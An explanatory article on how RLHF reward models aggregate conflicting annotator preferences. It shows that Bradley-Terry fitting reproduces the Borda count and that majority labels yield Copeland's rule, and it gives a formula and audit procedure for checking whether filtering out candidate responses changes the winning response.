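# Whether the winning response changes when candidate responses are removed before reward-model training

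## What is ranked, who ranks it, and what removal means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its output. Annotators compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, is trained on these choices to give a numerical score to any response to any prompt. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. When annotators agree, fitting the reward model estimates their shared view. When they disagree, the reward model still gives each response a single score, so fitting it combines their conflicting opinions, whether or not the developer sees it that way.

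*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) compares RLHF with social choice theory, the mathematical study of elections and other collective decisions. In both, people state preferences over options, and those preferences determine an outcome for everyone. A long-standing concern in social choice theory is that, under some voting rules, removing a losing candidate can change which of the remaining candidates wins, even though no voter has changed their mind. Developers also remove candidates when they filter responses out of their preference data, so the highest-scoring response might change for the same reason.

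### One prompt, from sampling to training

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, invented an example in which five people rank three colours, red (R), green (G) and blue (B). Each colour stands for a response to the same prompt.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | R | G | B |
| Three | B | R | G |

Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour". The developer first samples responses from the language model and may discard some, such as exact copies. The responses that remain for comparison form the candidate set, here R, G and B. This set is a small sample of all the texts the model could have written, unlike a ballot paper, which lists everyone who is standing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the number of variants of an answer in the set often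 reflects the sampling and filtering as much as human preference.

Annotators then compare the candidates, usually two at a time. If they rank a longer list, developers often convert the ranking into pairs. A ranking of three responses yields three pairs, so the five annotators supply fifteen comparisons, five for each pair of colours. The comparison distribution is how often annotators see each response or pair. It is even in this example, but the developer could have made it uneven.

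Next comes the reward model. Most developers fit it under the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. If r(X) and r(Y) are the rewards of two responses, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers X to Y is

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(X) − r(Y)))).

The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the probability unchanged because it depends only on the difference.

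Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice it minimises a loss, a total to which each comparison contributes

log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))).

A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the preferred response's reward is already 2 higher than the other's, and about 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Fitting therefore changes rewards most where the rejected response's reward is furthest above the preferred response's.

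The colours show why this is more than measurement. Three of the five annotators put B above R, and three put B above G. Matching those proportions would require B to lead each by about 0.41, so R and G would have equal rewards. Yet all five annotators put R above G, and no finite lead produces a probability of 100%. No set of rewards can fit all three results, even if R, G and B can each take any reward, so the minimum of the loss is a compromise among the fifteen comparisons. Because the reward of R also appears in the comparisons with G, the judgments about G can widen, narrow or perhaps reverse the gap between R and B.

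Halpern and colleagues describe the usual reading of the Bradley-Terry model as one in which annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noise around a shared truth. That reading suits questions with a right answer better than it suits the colours, where each of the five annotators has a settled taste that differs from the others'.

In the last stage the developer trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The standard objective is

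average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy, starting policy),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. A large β makes movement cheap and so pushes the policy harder towards high-reward responses.

### Winners, scores and cycles

The winner is the response in the candidate set with the highest aggregate score. If three responses have rewards of 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3, the one with 1.2 wins. Calling a response the winner does not mean it deserved to win, and different rules for aggregating the same judgments can produce different winners.

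A response's Borda score is its average win rate against opponents drawn from the comparison distribution, with a comparison against itself counting as one half. If 80% of annotators prefer X to Y, 40% prefer X to Z, and all three responses are equally likely as opponents, the Borda score of X is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.57. In Jean-Charles de Borda's eighteenth-century version, each voter ranks n candidates and gives n − 1 points to their first choice, n − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. The points a voter gives a candidate equal the number of rivals they rank below it, so the two versions order the responses identically when every annotator ranks everything and every opponent is equally likely. The orders can differ under other comparison distributions.

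A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every other response in head-to-head comparisons. A response that 51% of annotators prefer to all the others qualifies, even if the other 49% rank it last. The Borda score takes the size of each margin into account, so the Condorcet winner does not always have the highest Borda score.

Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. Suppose one annotator ranks X over Y over Z, a second ranks Y over Z over X, and a third ranks Z over X over Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces the discovery of majority cycles to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

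### What a filter takes out

"Filtering" can mean operations that leave quite different data behind, and the colours make the difference easy to count. Suppose the developer dislikes G.

The developer can remove G before any annotator sees it. The candidate set is then R and B, and the five annotators produce five comparisons.

The developer can instead remove G after annotation, along with every comparison that includes it. This deletes ten of the fifteen comparisons and leaves the five between R and B.

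Pair filtering drops some comparisons but keeps the responses in the data, so it changes the comparison distribution without changing the candidate set. For example, the developer might discard the five comparisons between G and B because annotators split three to two on them. Ten comparisons and all three colours remain, but G is now compared only with R, and it loses all five of those comparisons.

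Early and late removal of G leave the same number of comparisons between R and B, but the judgments are the same only if G's presence doesn't affect how the annotators judge R against B. Late removal is better for auditing a filter because the discarded comparisons still exist, so an auditor can fit the reward model with and without them while keeping the other labels the same. After early removal, the auditor doesn't know how the annotators would have judged G.

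Once the reward model is trained, removing G from a list of scored responses cannot change the order of R and B, because their scores are fixed. Removing G can change that order only if the developer fits the rewards again on the remaining data. From here on, "removal" therefore means taking out a response and all its comparisons before the reward model is trained.

### Arrow, Sen and Luce on irrelevant alternatives

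The principle that a third option should not affect the choice between two others is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). At least three different conditions share this name, and a rule can satisfy one while violating another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's condition concerns changes in people's preferences. If each person orders X and Y the same way in two profiles (complete lists of everybody's rankings), the collective order of X and Y must be the same in both. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies this to annotators, whose views of a third output must not affect how the rule ranks the first two. In the colour example, suppose the three annotators who rank B over R over G move G up a place, to B over G over R. Nobody has changed their view of R against B, so Arrow's condition requires the collective order of R and B to stay the same. All three colours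 remain candidates throughout. The condition matters in social choice chiefly because Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy both it and a few other requirements that seem modest.

Arrow illustrated independence of irrelevant alternatives with a candidate who dies after the poll. In his example, the voters' preferences stay the same and the list of candidates shrinks. *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives* (Blin, 1976) calls the example unrelated to the condition, which is about changes in preferences, not about which alternatives are available. The philosopher Bengt Hansson thought Arrow had confused two conditions, though other scholars have defended Arrow.

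The case of the dead candidate fits contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen called property alpha, much better. It requires that a winner still win after other candidates are removed. Formally, if C(T) is what a rule chooses from a set T, and S is a subset of T, then every member of C(T) that lies in S must also belong to C(S). *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) illustrates a violation with someone who picks apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse. In the colour example, if the rule chooses R or B from all three colours, it must choose the same colour after G is removed.

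Neither condition implies the other. Pairwise majority voting satisfies Arrow's condition, since the majority between X and Y depends only on how people order X and Y. But in the majority cycle above, any rule that names one overall winner and follows the majority when two candidates are left violates contraction consistency. If it names X, removing Y makes Z the winner by two votes to one, and a similar removal changes the winner if it names Y or Z. Conversely, if a developer computes Borda scores once over the full candidate set and keeps them when candidates are removed, the top-scoring remaining candidate always wins, so contraction consistency holds. But Borda counting violates Arrow's condition, as the later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* notes.

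The same confusion appears in work on RLHF. Maura-Rivero and colleagues define IIA in Arrow's sense, as a condition on what happens when preferences over other options change. Their example starts with only R and B, then adds G without changing anyone's ranking of R and B. This is a valid test of contraction consistency, read from the smaller set to the larger, but not of the condition they defined.

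The psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 condition is about choosing, not aggregating. It holds that a chooser's odds between X and Y do not depend on what else is on offer. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applies the condition to a randomly drawn individual and gives an example where it fails. Half the population loves dogs, half loves cats, and a model has to guess someone's favourite pet. Offered "dog" and "cat", people choose each half the time. If "feline" is added and is just as attractive as "cat", Luce's condition keeps the odds between "dog" and "cat" even, so each word gets a third. But the new word doesn't change how many people love dogs, so a more sensible prediction keeps "dog" at one half and gives "cat" and "feline" a quarter each. That moves the odds between "dog" and "cat" from 1:1 to 2:1. Contraction consistency still holds, because "dog" comes first among the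 three and ties for first after "feline" is removed.

The pet example is a thought experiment, but it is relevant in practice because Luce's condition is built into the standard mathematics. The Bradley-Terry model is the two-option case of the logit models, a family of choice models that all assume the condition. Xu and colleagues add that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common set-up, in which annotators see responses in pairs. Annotators then see no other responses that could influence their choice.

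These conditions roughly match the kinds of filtering. Removing responses after annotation tests contraction consistency, which is the main question about removals. The remaining judgments stay the same, so any change of winner comes from the aggregation.

Removing a response before annotation tests both contraction consistency and whether annotators judge the remaining responses as they would have with the removed one in view. If they choose from lists, Luce's condition is the relevant standard. People can have good reasons to violate it. Blin retells a story about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who plays safe by preferring steak to spaghetti, then learns that lobster is on the menu, takes this as a sign of a good kitchen and switches to spaghetti. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences lists such cases, in which the set of options is itself information, among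 the standing objections to property alpha for individual choosers. An annotator who sees one very careful answer in a list might likewise mark down answers that would otherwise have looked adequate. If the winner changes when a response is removed before annotation, the cause could be the aggregation or the annotators, and the remaining comparisons are not enough to tell which.

Pair filtering keeps every candidate, so it does not test contraction consistency. It is closer to a test of Arrow's condition. A developer can drop only comparisons that involve G, keep all five between R and B, and see whether the order of R and B changes. This matches Arrow's condition only loosely, because Arrow compared complete rankings with other complete rankings, while pair filtering leaves some comparisons missing. A reward model's order of R and B could stay the same when one set of pairs is dropped and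 change when another is.

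## Working out which voting rule the reward model applies

Whether removing G can change the winner depends on which voting rule the reward model applies. The developer's choice of labels and loss determines that rule. If annotators compare responses in pairs and the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to their individual choices, the reward model applies the Borda rule, so the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest reward.

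This mathematical result assumes unlimited comparisons for a single prompt, so that the recorded proportions match the views of the whole annotator population. It also assumes that each response's reward can be set independently of the others. A real reward model is trained on few comparisons per prompt and scores every response with one shared set of parameters, so it follows the rule only approximately.

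### Why rewards follow average win rates

The proof starts from the loss. Suppose X meets Z in n comparisons and wins w of them. Let p be the predicted chance that X wins, which is the logistic function of r(X) − r(Z). Raising r(X) very slightly has two effects. Each of the w wins fits better, which lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p. Each of the n − w defeats fits worse, which raises it at a rate of p. The overall rate of change is

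(n − w) × p − w × (1 − p) = np − w.

Here np is the predicted number of wins for X over Z, and w is the actual number. Adding up over all of X's opponents gives the slope of the loss with respect to r(X), which is X's predicted wins minus its actual wins. At the minimum this slope must be zero for every response. If X had won more often than predicted, for example, raising r(X) would reduce the loss further. So at the minimum, for every response,

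predicted average win rate = observed average win rate.

The equation constrains only the averages. Predictions for particular pairs can be badly wrong, as long as each response's errors cancel out.

It remains to show that a higher win rate means a higher reward. Let f(t) be the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for a response with reward t, taken over the same opponents as its Borda score. Each predicted win rate rises with t, so f(t) rises too. The equation above now becomes

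Borda score of X = f(r(X)).

Since f is the same increasing function for every response, X has a higher reward than Y exactly when X has a higher Borda score. The responses share one f only because each is compared with the same mix of opponents, so this result can fail when pairs are sampled unevenly.

### From tournament tables to RLHF

Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the preference probabilities came from a Bradley-Terry model, in which one set of true rewards determines all the probabilities. Under that assumption, at least with unlimited data, removing responses cannot change the order of those that remain, because fitting any subset recovers the same differences between their rewards.

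The proof above doesn't need the assumption, because it works for any set of win rates for which the loss has a minimum. Halpern and colleagues say that *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) came closest to stating the result in this general form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell then applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They prove that the reward model uses Borda count to combine preferences that conflict because of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity.

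They also checked the result in a synthetic experiment. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number. An option of 0.8 or more was worth twice its number half of the time and zero the other half, depending on a hidden variable. Each option's average value therefore equaled its number, but 0.7 would win about 80% of its comparisons and 0.9 about 50%. The learned rewards closely followed the win rates rather than the average values.

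Sometimes the loss has no minimum. For example, if the developer removes B from the colours, only the unanimous comparisons of R with G remain, and every increase in R's lead over G lowers the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues regularise the loss by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards, where λ is a positive number the developer sets. The penalty keeps the rewards finite and guarantees a single minimum.

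Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give the matching equation:

observed average win rate = λ × reward + predicted average win rate.

The constant depends on how the developer scales the loss. If the loss is a sum over pairs, λ divided by the number of responses replaces λ. With either scaling, both terms on the right increase with the reward, so the argument about f still holds. Regularisation shrinks the gaps between rewards, but the rewards still follow the Borda order.

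### Solving the colour example

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count fifteen comparisons from five annotators, of which R wins seven, B six and G two. R beats G five times and B twice, B beats R and G three times each, and G beats B twice. R is the Borda winner because it has the most wins, but B is the Condorcet winner because three of the five annotators rank it first.

The fitted rewards agree. With B's reward set at 0, R gets about 0.31 and G about −1.24. These rewards imply the following predictions.

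| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| R over G | 100% | 82% |
| R over B | 40% | 58% |
| B over G | 60% | 78% |

Each response has the same average win rate against its two rivals in both columns, as the proof requires: 70% for R, 60% for B and 20% for G. Yet each prediction for a pair is wrong by about 18 percentage points. The reward model favors R over B, so an auditor who tested it on that pair would find that it disagreed with the three out of five annotators who prefer B.

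The reward model also doesn't apply the Kemeny voting rule, which chooses the order that matches the most comparisons. The fitted order R, B, G matches ten of the fifteen, while B, R, G matches eleven. Adding a penalty of λ = 0.1 to a loss that sums the proportions for each pair narrows R's lead over B from 0.31 to about 0.26, but R still wins.

With G removed, only the five comparisons between R and B remain, and the fitted rewards can match B's three-to-two win exactly. B's reward is then higher than R's by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The winner changes from R to B even though the annotators' preferences stay the same.

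The reversal happens because R's wins over G counted toward its total. Five of R's seven wins were against G, compared with three of B's six, so removing G leaves R with two wins and B with three.

The two annotators who rank R over G over B each give R two points and B none, which puts R four points ahead of B. The three who rank B over R over G each give B two points and R one, which puts B three points ahead, so R wins by one point overall. Removing G reverses the result because G no longer separates R from B in the first two annotators' rankings. Each of those annotators now puts R ahead by one point instead of two, and B wins by three points to two.

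A reversal doesn't require everyone to agree about G. In a proof about a different question, Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example with three options, where 60% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 90% prefer Y to Z. The Borda scores are 0.57 for X, 0.60 for Y and 0.33 for Z, so Y wins. Without Z, X would beat Y by 60% to 40%.

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Eric Maskin defends this kind of sensitivity, arguing that Arrow's version of independence is too strict because it prevents a rule from reflecting how strongly people hold their preferences. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) describes Maskin's modified version, which lets the collective order of two candidates also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. Maskin shows that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with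 several other axioms.

On that view, the two annotators who place G between R and B have shown a stronger preference than the three who rank B immediately above R. This is harder to accept for language-model responses than for candidates in an election, because G is in the set only because the language model happened to produce it and the developer happened to keep it. If the developer discards G, the two annotators still care about R and B as much as before, but their preference for R counts half as much.

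### Majority labels give Copeland's rule

All of this assumes that the developer keeps the individual votes. Reducing the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward model changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects do this and treat the minority's votes as noise.

After the reduction, the recorded win rate in each pair is 100% or 0%, leaving ties aside, so a response's average win rate is the share of opponents that it beats by a majority. The proof still applies to these new proportions, so the rewards rank responses by their number of pairwise majority wins. This ranking is a Borda count of the majority labels, which is equivalent to Copeland's rule applied to the original votes.

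Under Copeland's rule, B wins the colour example because it beats both R and G, while R beats only G and G beats neither. R's five-to-nil victory over G counts for no more than B's three-to-two victory over G, so R loses the advantage that had put it first. B also wins if the developer removes G, but with other preferences Copeland's rule has its own problems when responses are removed.

Majority labels also make regularisation essential here. The three labels fit the order B, R, G perfectly, so without a penalty the gaps between the rewards would grow without limit. With one label per pair and λ = 0.1, the rewards for B, R and G are about 1.76, 0 and −1.76. With λ = 0.01, they are about 3.39, 0 and −3.39. The size of the gaps depends on the penalty the developer chose, not on how many annotators were on each side.

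A single annotator's label for each pair looks the same in the data as a majority label. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that, when a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. But with only one label per pair, that label is the only "majority" in the data, and most annotators might disagree with it.

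In the colours example, suppose the developer draws one of the five annotators at random for each of the three pairs. R always beats G, but B has only a 60% chance of beating R and a 60% chance of beating G. Counting wins, R comes first in 40% of draws, B comes first in 36%, and all three tie in the remaining 24%. Averaged over many draws, the wins for R, B and G are in the ratio 7:6:2, the same as in the Borda count. So single labels give Copeland's rule for the labels the developer happened to collect, but not reliably for the population.

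Label type also explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-model training to computing Copeland winners, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it gives Borda winners. The example in *A Minimaximalist Approach* contains only unanimous preferences and even splits. If a unanimous preference counts as one win and an even split as half a win, the Borda and Copeland orders are identical. The orders can differ once the data include a split such as three to two.

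### How the loss can change the rule

The slope of the loss was predicted wins minus actual wins because the Bradley-Terry loss is logistic. Other losses have different slopes. The hinge loss, for example, adds nothing if the preferred response's reward is at least 1 higher than the other's, and otherwise adds the shortfall. Fitting all fifteen colour comparisons with the hinge loss gives R and B equal rewards, both 1 above G, although the same votes made R the winner under the logistic loss.

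*Differential Voting* (2026) argues that the choice of loss determines the population-level voting rule. It proposes losses designed to approach Copeland's or Kemeny's rule and compares them with Bradley-Terry losses on synthetic preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) matches common alignment losses to voting rules, and classifies Bradley-Terry losses as Borda-like when annotators differ in ways the data do not record.

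Many voting rules cannot be computed from pooled pairwise comparisons, whatever loss the reward model is trained with. Suppose one annotator ranks Y over X over Z and another ranks Z over X over Y. Every pair splits evenly, as it also would if the rankings were X over Y over Z and Z over Y over X. X has no first-choice votes in the first case and one in the second, so the pooled comparisons do not determine how many first-choice votes a response has. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give fixed points for each place in a ranking, only Borda's rule and its equivalents can be computed from pairwise proportions. Copeland's rule can be too, but it does not award points by place.

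### Identifying the rule from a pipeline's description

An auditor can usually work out the rule from four details of the training pipeline, and should take them in this order.

1. Find out what each label records. If the developer kept every annotator's vote, start from Borda. If the developer took a majority vote on each pair, start from Copeland. If each pair has one annotator's label, the reward model counts wins among those labels, and another draw of annotators could produce another winner. Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" need a different model. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) covers such data, and there the strength of a preference can affect the scores as well as its direction. A description that mentions only "human preferences" leaves the choice between Borda and Copeland open, so the auditor should ask for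 the raw votes.

2. Find out how the developer chose the pairs. If every pair appears equally often, a response's win rate gives all its opponents the same weight and the ordinary Borda or Copeland count applies. If some pairs appear more often than others, the auditor cannot assume either count without checking the comparison distribution.

3. Look up the loss. Descriptions often list the Bradley-Terry loss as logistic loss or binary cross-entropy on reward differences. With any other loss, the auditor needs a separate proof or a test on a small example such as the colours.

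4. Check what the regularisation penalises. A penalty on the squared rewards, with the same λ for every response, preserves the order. Weight decay shrinks the network's parameters instead, and the proof does not cover it. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves used weight decay when they trained reward models based on a language model, so even there the Borda result describes the idealised calculation more exactly than the trained network.

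## Checking whether a removal changes the winning response

Because a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda score, an auditor can use the annotators' win rates to predict the effect of a removal before training the model. The prediction depends on how far one response leads another and how much of that lead comes from comparisons with the response the developer plans to remove.

### The removal formula

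Let D(z) be response z's share of the comparison distribution, so that the shares of all the candidates add up to 1. The Borda score of X is the sum, over every response z, of D(z) × P(X over z), with P(X over X) set at one half. Subtracting Y's score from X's gives

gap = sum over all z of D(z) × [P(X over z) − P(Y over z)].

Each opponent contributes one term, which is positive if X does better than Y against that opponent and negative if Y does better. In the colour example, each share is one third, and R leads B by 0.067.

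| Opponent | R's win rate | B's win rate | Difference | Term (difference ÷ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.033 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.033 |
| G | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.133 |
| Total | | | | 0.067 |

Removing z takes its term out of the sum. The remaining shares then have to grow until they add up to 1 again, which means dividing by 1 − D(z):

new gap = (gap − z's term) / (1 − D(z)).

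The divisor is positive, so it can widen the gap but not change its sign. If X is ahead, X and Y therefore switch order exactly when z's term is larger than X's lead. G's term of 0.133 is larger than R's lead of 0.067, so B now leads, and the new gap is (0.067 − 0.133) / (2/3), or −0.10.

Removing several responses means subtracting all their terms and dividing by 1 minus their combined share. Two removals that each preserve the order can reverse it together. If X leads Y by 0.05 and two opponents each contribute 0.03 to that lead, X stays ahead when one of them is removed but falls behind when both are.

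The formula also works for majority labels if the auditor replaces each win rate with 1 for a majority win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie. R and B both beat G by a majority, so G's term is zero. This is why B wins under Copeland's rule with or without G.

The formula assumes that both responses in a pair are independent draws from D. If the developer chose pairs in some other way, the auditor should refit the rewards instead of using the formula.

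### When no removal can change the order

Two win rates cannot differ by more than 1, so an opponent's term cannot exceed its share D(z). Therefore, if X's lead over Y is larger than the combined share of the responses removed, Y cannot overtake X. For a winner, it is enough to check the lead over the runner-up, because every other lead is at least as large. For example, with ten equally frequent responses, a lead of 0.15 is safe against any single removal, which takes out a share of 0.1, but may not be safe against two, which take out 0.2.

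The rule is cautious because it allows for an opponent z that X always beats and Y never beats. The auditor can tighten it if each annotator has a consistent ranking. Anyone who ranks X above z and z above Y must also rank X above Y, so the difference between X's and Y's win rates against z cannot exceed P(X over Y). X's lead then only needs to exceed the removed share multiplied by P(X over Y). In the colour example, that product is 1/3 × 0.4, or 0.133, which equals G's term.

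Sometimes no removal can put response Y ahead of response X, however small X's lead. Suppose X does at least as well as Y against every other response, and at least half the annotators prefer X to Y. Then none of the terms is negative, so whatever the developer removes, the remaining terms add up to a gap of zero or more, and Y can at most tie with X.

This condition holds whenever the Bradley-Terry model is true, because a higher reward gives X a better chance than Y of being preferred to any other response. It also holds under a weaker assumption, strong stochastic transitivity. If at least half the annotators prefer X to Y, and at least half prefer Y to z, this assumption requires P(X over z) to be at least as large as both of those proportions.

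That is enough because, if at least half prefer X to Y, X's win rate against any opponent z is at least as high as Y's. If Y wins or ties against z, this follows directly from the assumption. If Y loses to z and X does not, X has the higher win rate. If z beats both, applying the assumption to z, X and Y in that order shows that z does at least as well against Y as against X, so X does at least as well against z as Y does.

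The colours violate the assumption. Three of the five annotators prefer B to R and all five prefer R to G, so the assumption requires all five to prefer B to G, but only three do. The majority preferences still form a consistent ranking, with B first, R second and G third. Removing G changes the winner anyway, because the Borda score also depends on the size of each majority.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses the cycle sum as a quick check on the Bradley-Terry model. For any three responses, add the log-odds of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Under the Bradley-Terry model the total is zero, because each log-odds is a difference in rewards and the differences cancel. In the earlier example, where 60% prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z and 90% prefer Y to Z, the sum is 0.41 + 2.20 − 0.41, or 2.20. Given the 60% for X over Y and the 90% for Y over Z, the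 model would predict a 93% preference for X over Z, rather than 60%. If the cycle sum is zero for every triple, no removal can reverse any order. If it is nonzero, a removal might reverse an order but need not, since X may still do at least as well as Y against every other response.

### A reversal without near-duplicates

In the colour example, all five annotators place R and G next to each other, which makes G a near-duplicate of R. A developer who merges near-duplicates still has other things to worry about, as the following seven annotators show.

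| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Y | X | Z |
| Two | X | Z | Y |
| One | X | Y | Z |

Each pair of responses is separated by the third in at least one of the seven rankings. With two points for a first place and one for a second, X gets 10 points, Y gets 9 and Z gets 2, so X wins. If Z is removed, Y wins instead, beating X by four votes to three.

X leads Y by 0.048 in the formula. All seven annotators prefer X to Z and five prefer Y to Z, so Z's term is (1 − 5/7) / 3, or 0.095, about twice the lead.

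Z is last in five of the seven rankings and loses to both other responses, so a quality filter would probably discard it first. But two annotators rank Z between X and Y, which makes their preference for X over Y count double while Z is included. Y beats both X and Z, so there is no majority cycle. A reversal therefore doesn't require near-duplicates or cycles.

### Auditing a filter

An auditor who still has the discarded comparisons can test a filter in five steps.

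1. Estimate the win rates. For each pair of responses to a prompt, record how many annotators compared them and how many preferred each. Calculate the Borda scores and apply the safety rule, which may clear many prompts immediately. The relevant share is the removed responses' share of D, not the share of comparisons lost. Removing G takes out one third of D but two thirds of the comparisons.

2. Delete responses on paper. Try each losing response alone, then the groups that the filter would remove together, such as all the long answers or everything from an older model. To find the smallest removal that lets a particular rival overtake the winner, sort the other responses by their terms, largest first, and remove them in that order until their total exceeds the winner's lead. No smaller number of removals can do it. Repeat this for each rival.

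3. Refit the reward model. Because a real network shares its parameters across prompts, a removal on one prompt can move scores on another. Train several times with and without the removed responses, using different random seeds, because two runs on identical data can also disagree. Then delete the same number of comparisons at random and refit again. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used this control to separate the effect of removing particular candidates from the effect of having less data.

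4. Bootstrap the result. Draw a new sample of annotators, with replacement, from the original ones and repeat the calculation, perhaps a thousand times. Sample annotators, not single comparisons, because one person's comparisons are related to each other.

5. Report the smallest removal that changes the winner, the winner's lead before and after, and how often the change appears in the bootstrap samples.

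The colours example shows how much the fourth step can add. Each bootstrap sample of five contains k annotators who rank R over G over B, and 5 − k who rank B over R over G. R wins the full set when k is at least 2, and B wins after G is removed when k is at most 2, so the reversal appears only when k is exactly 2. This happens in 35% of bootstrap samples, while R wins either way in 32% and B wins either way in 34%. The reversal is certain if the original five annotators are the whole population of interest, but five are far too few to establish it for a larger population. With 100 annotators in the same proportions, it would appear in about 88% of bootstrap samples.

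The same problem affects every estimated win rate. When 60% of n annotators prefer one response to another, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n).

If 60% of annotators prefer one response in a pair, the standard error of that share is 22 percentage points with five annotators and 4.9 points with 100. With 100 annotators, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 50.4% to 69.6%. An observed 60–40 split needs at least 93 annotators for the interval to exclude an even split. If the true share is 60%, about half of all samples of that size will show a smaller majority, and their intervals will include an even split. To have an 80% chance of detecting the majority, the auditor needs about 194 annotators on that one pair. With only five, most of the sample will favor the less preferred response 32% of the time.

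Those annotators don't each have to supply many labels. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, cite a data set from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. It holds 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, fewer than three each on average. Single votes from many people are enough to estimate average win rates, which are all that Borda scores require. But they don't show how much people benefit on average from each option, because a mild preference and a strong one can produce the same vote. The audit can therefore show that a removal changes the winner, but not which of the two winners would serve people better.

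### How often majorities cycle

A winning response can remain the sole winner under every possible removal of other responses only if it is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats each of the others head to head. Otherwise, some response beats or ties it, and it is no longer the sole winner when only those two are left. With three responses, being a Condorcet winner is also enough, because removing a loser leaves a single pair. How often removals can change the winner therefore depends partly on how often Condorcet winners exist.

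Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, provided there are at least three annotators. If there are n responses, the chance of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* describes this as a result about growing numbers of annotators, but in the theorem it is the number of responses that grows.

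The proof covers two ways of generating rankings. In the first, every annotator draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. The second is the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way. The proof requires the weights to stay between two fixed limits, however many responses there are.

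Under the Luce model, the chance that an annotator ranks X above Y is X's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. If the set of responses stays fixed and their weights differ, the recorded majorities settle into the order of the weights as more annotators rank the responses, and the cycles disappear. The cycles in this version of the theorem therefore come from having few annotators for the number of responses. But when all rankings are equally likely, every pair is evenly split in the population, so the majorities still depend on chance however many people vote.

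Neither version describes a typical preference data set very well. Annotators agree that some responses are terrible, so some rankings are more likely than others. Limits on the weights are more realistic for many similar samples from one model than for a set that mixes good answers with gibberish. The theorem also leaves the constants unspecified, so it gives no useful probability for the small candidate sets that annotators usually see.

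For three responses, Liu and colleagues instead ran a simulation over every possible mix of the six rankings and found that about 6% produce a cycle. The simulation treats all mixes as equally likely, so this figure is not an estimate of how often real annotators' rankings form cycles. The figure also leaves out cases like the colours and the seven annotators above, where a removal changes the winner without any cycle.

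A Condorcet winner can exist even when lower-ranked responses form a cycle. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. They therefore also calculate how often a Condorcet winner exists. Under the same assumptions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the probability falls in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators, where n is the number of responses, and the rate approaches 1/n as the number of annotators grows. With three annotators, a hundred times as many responses would make a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely.

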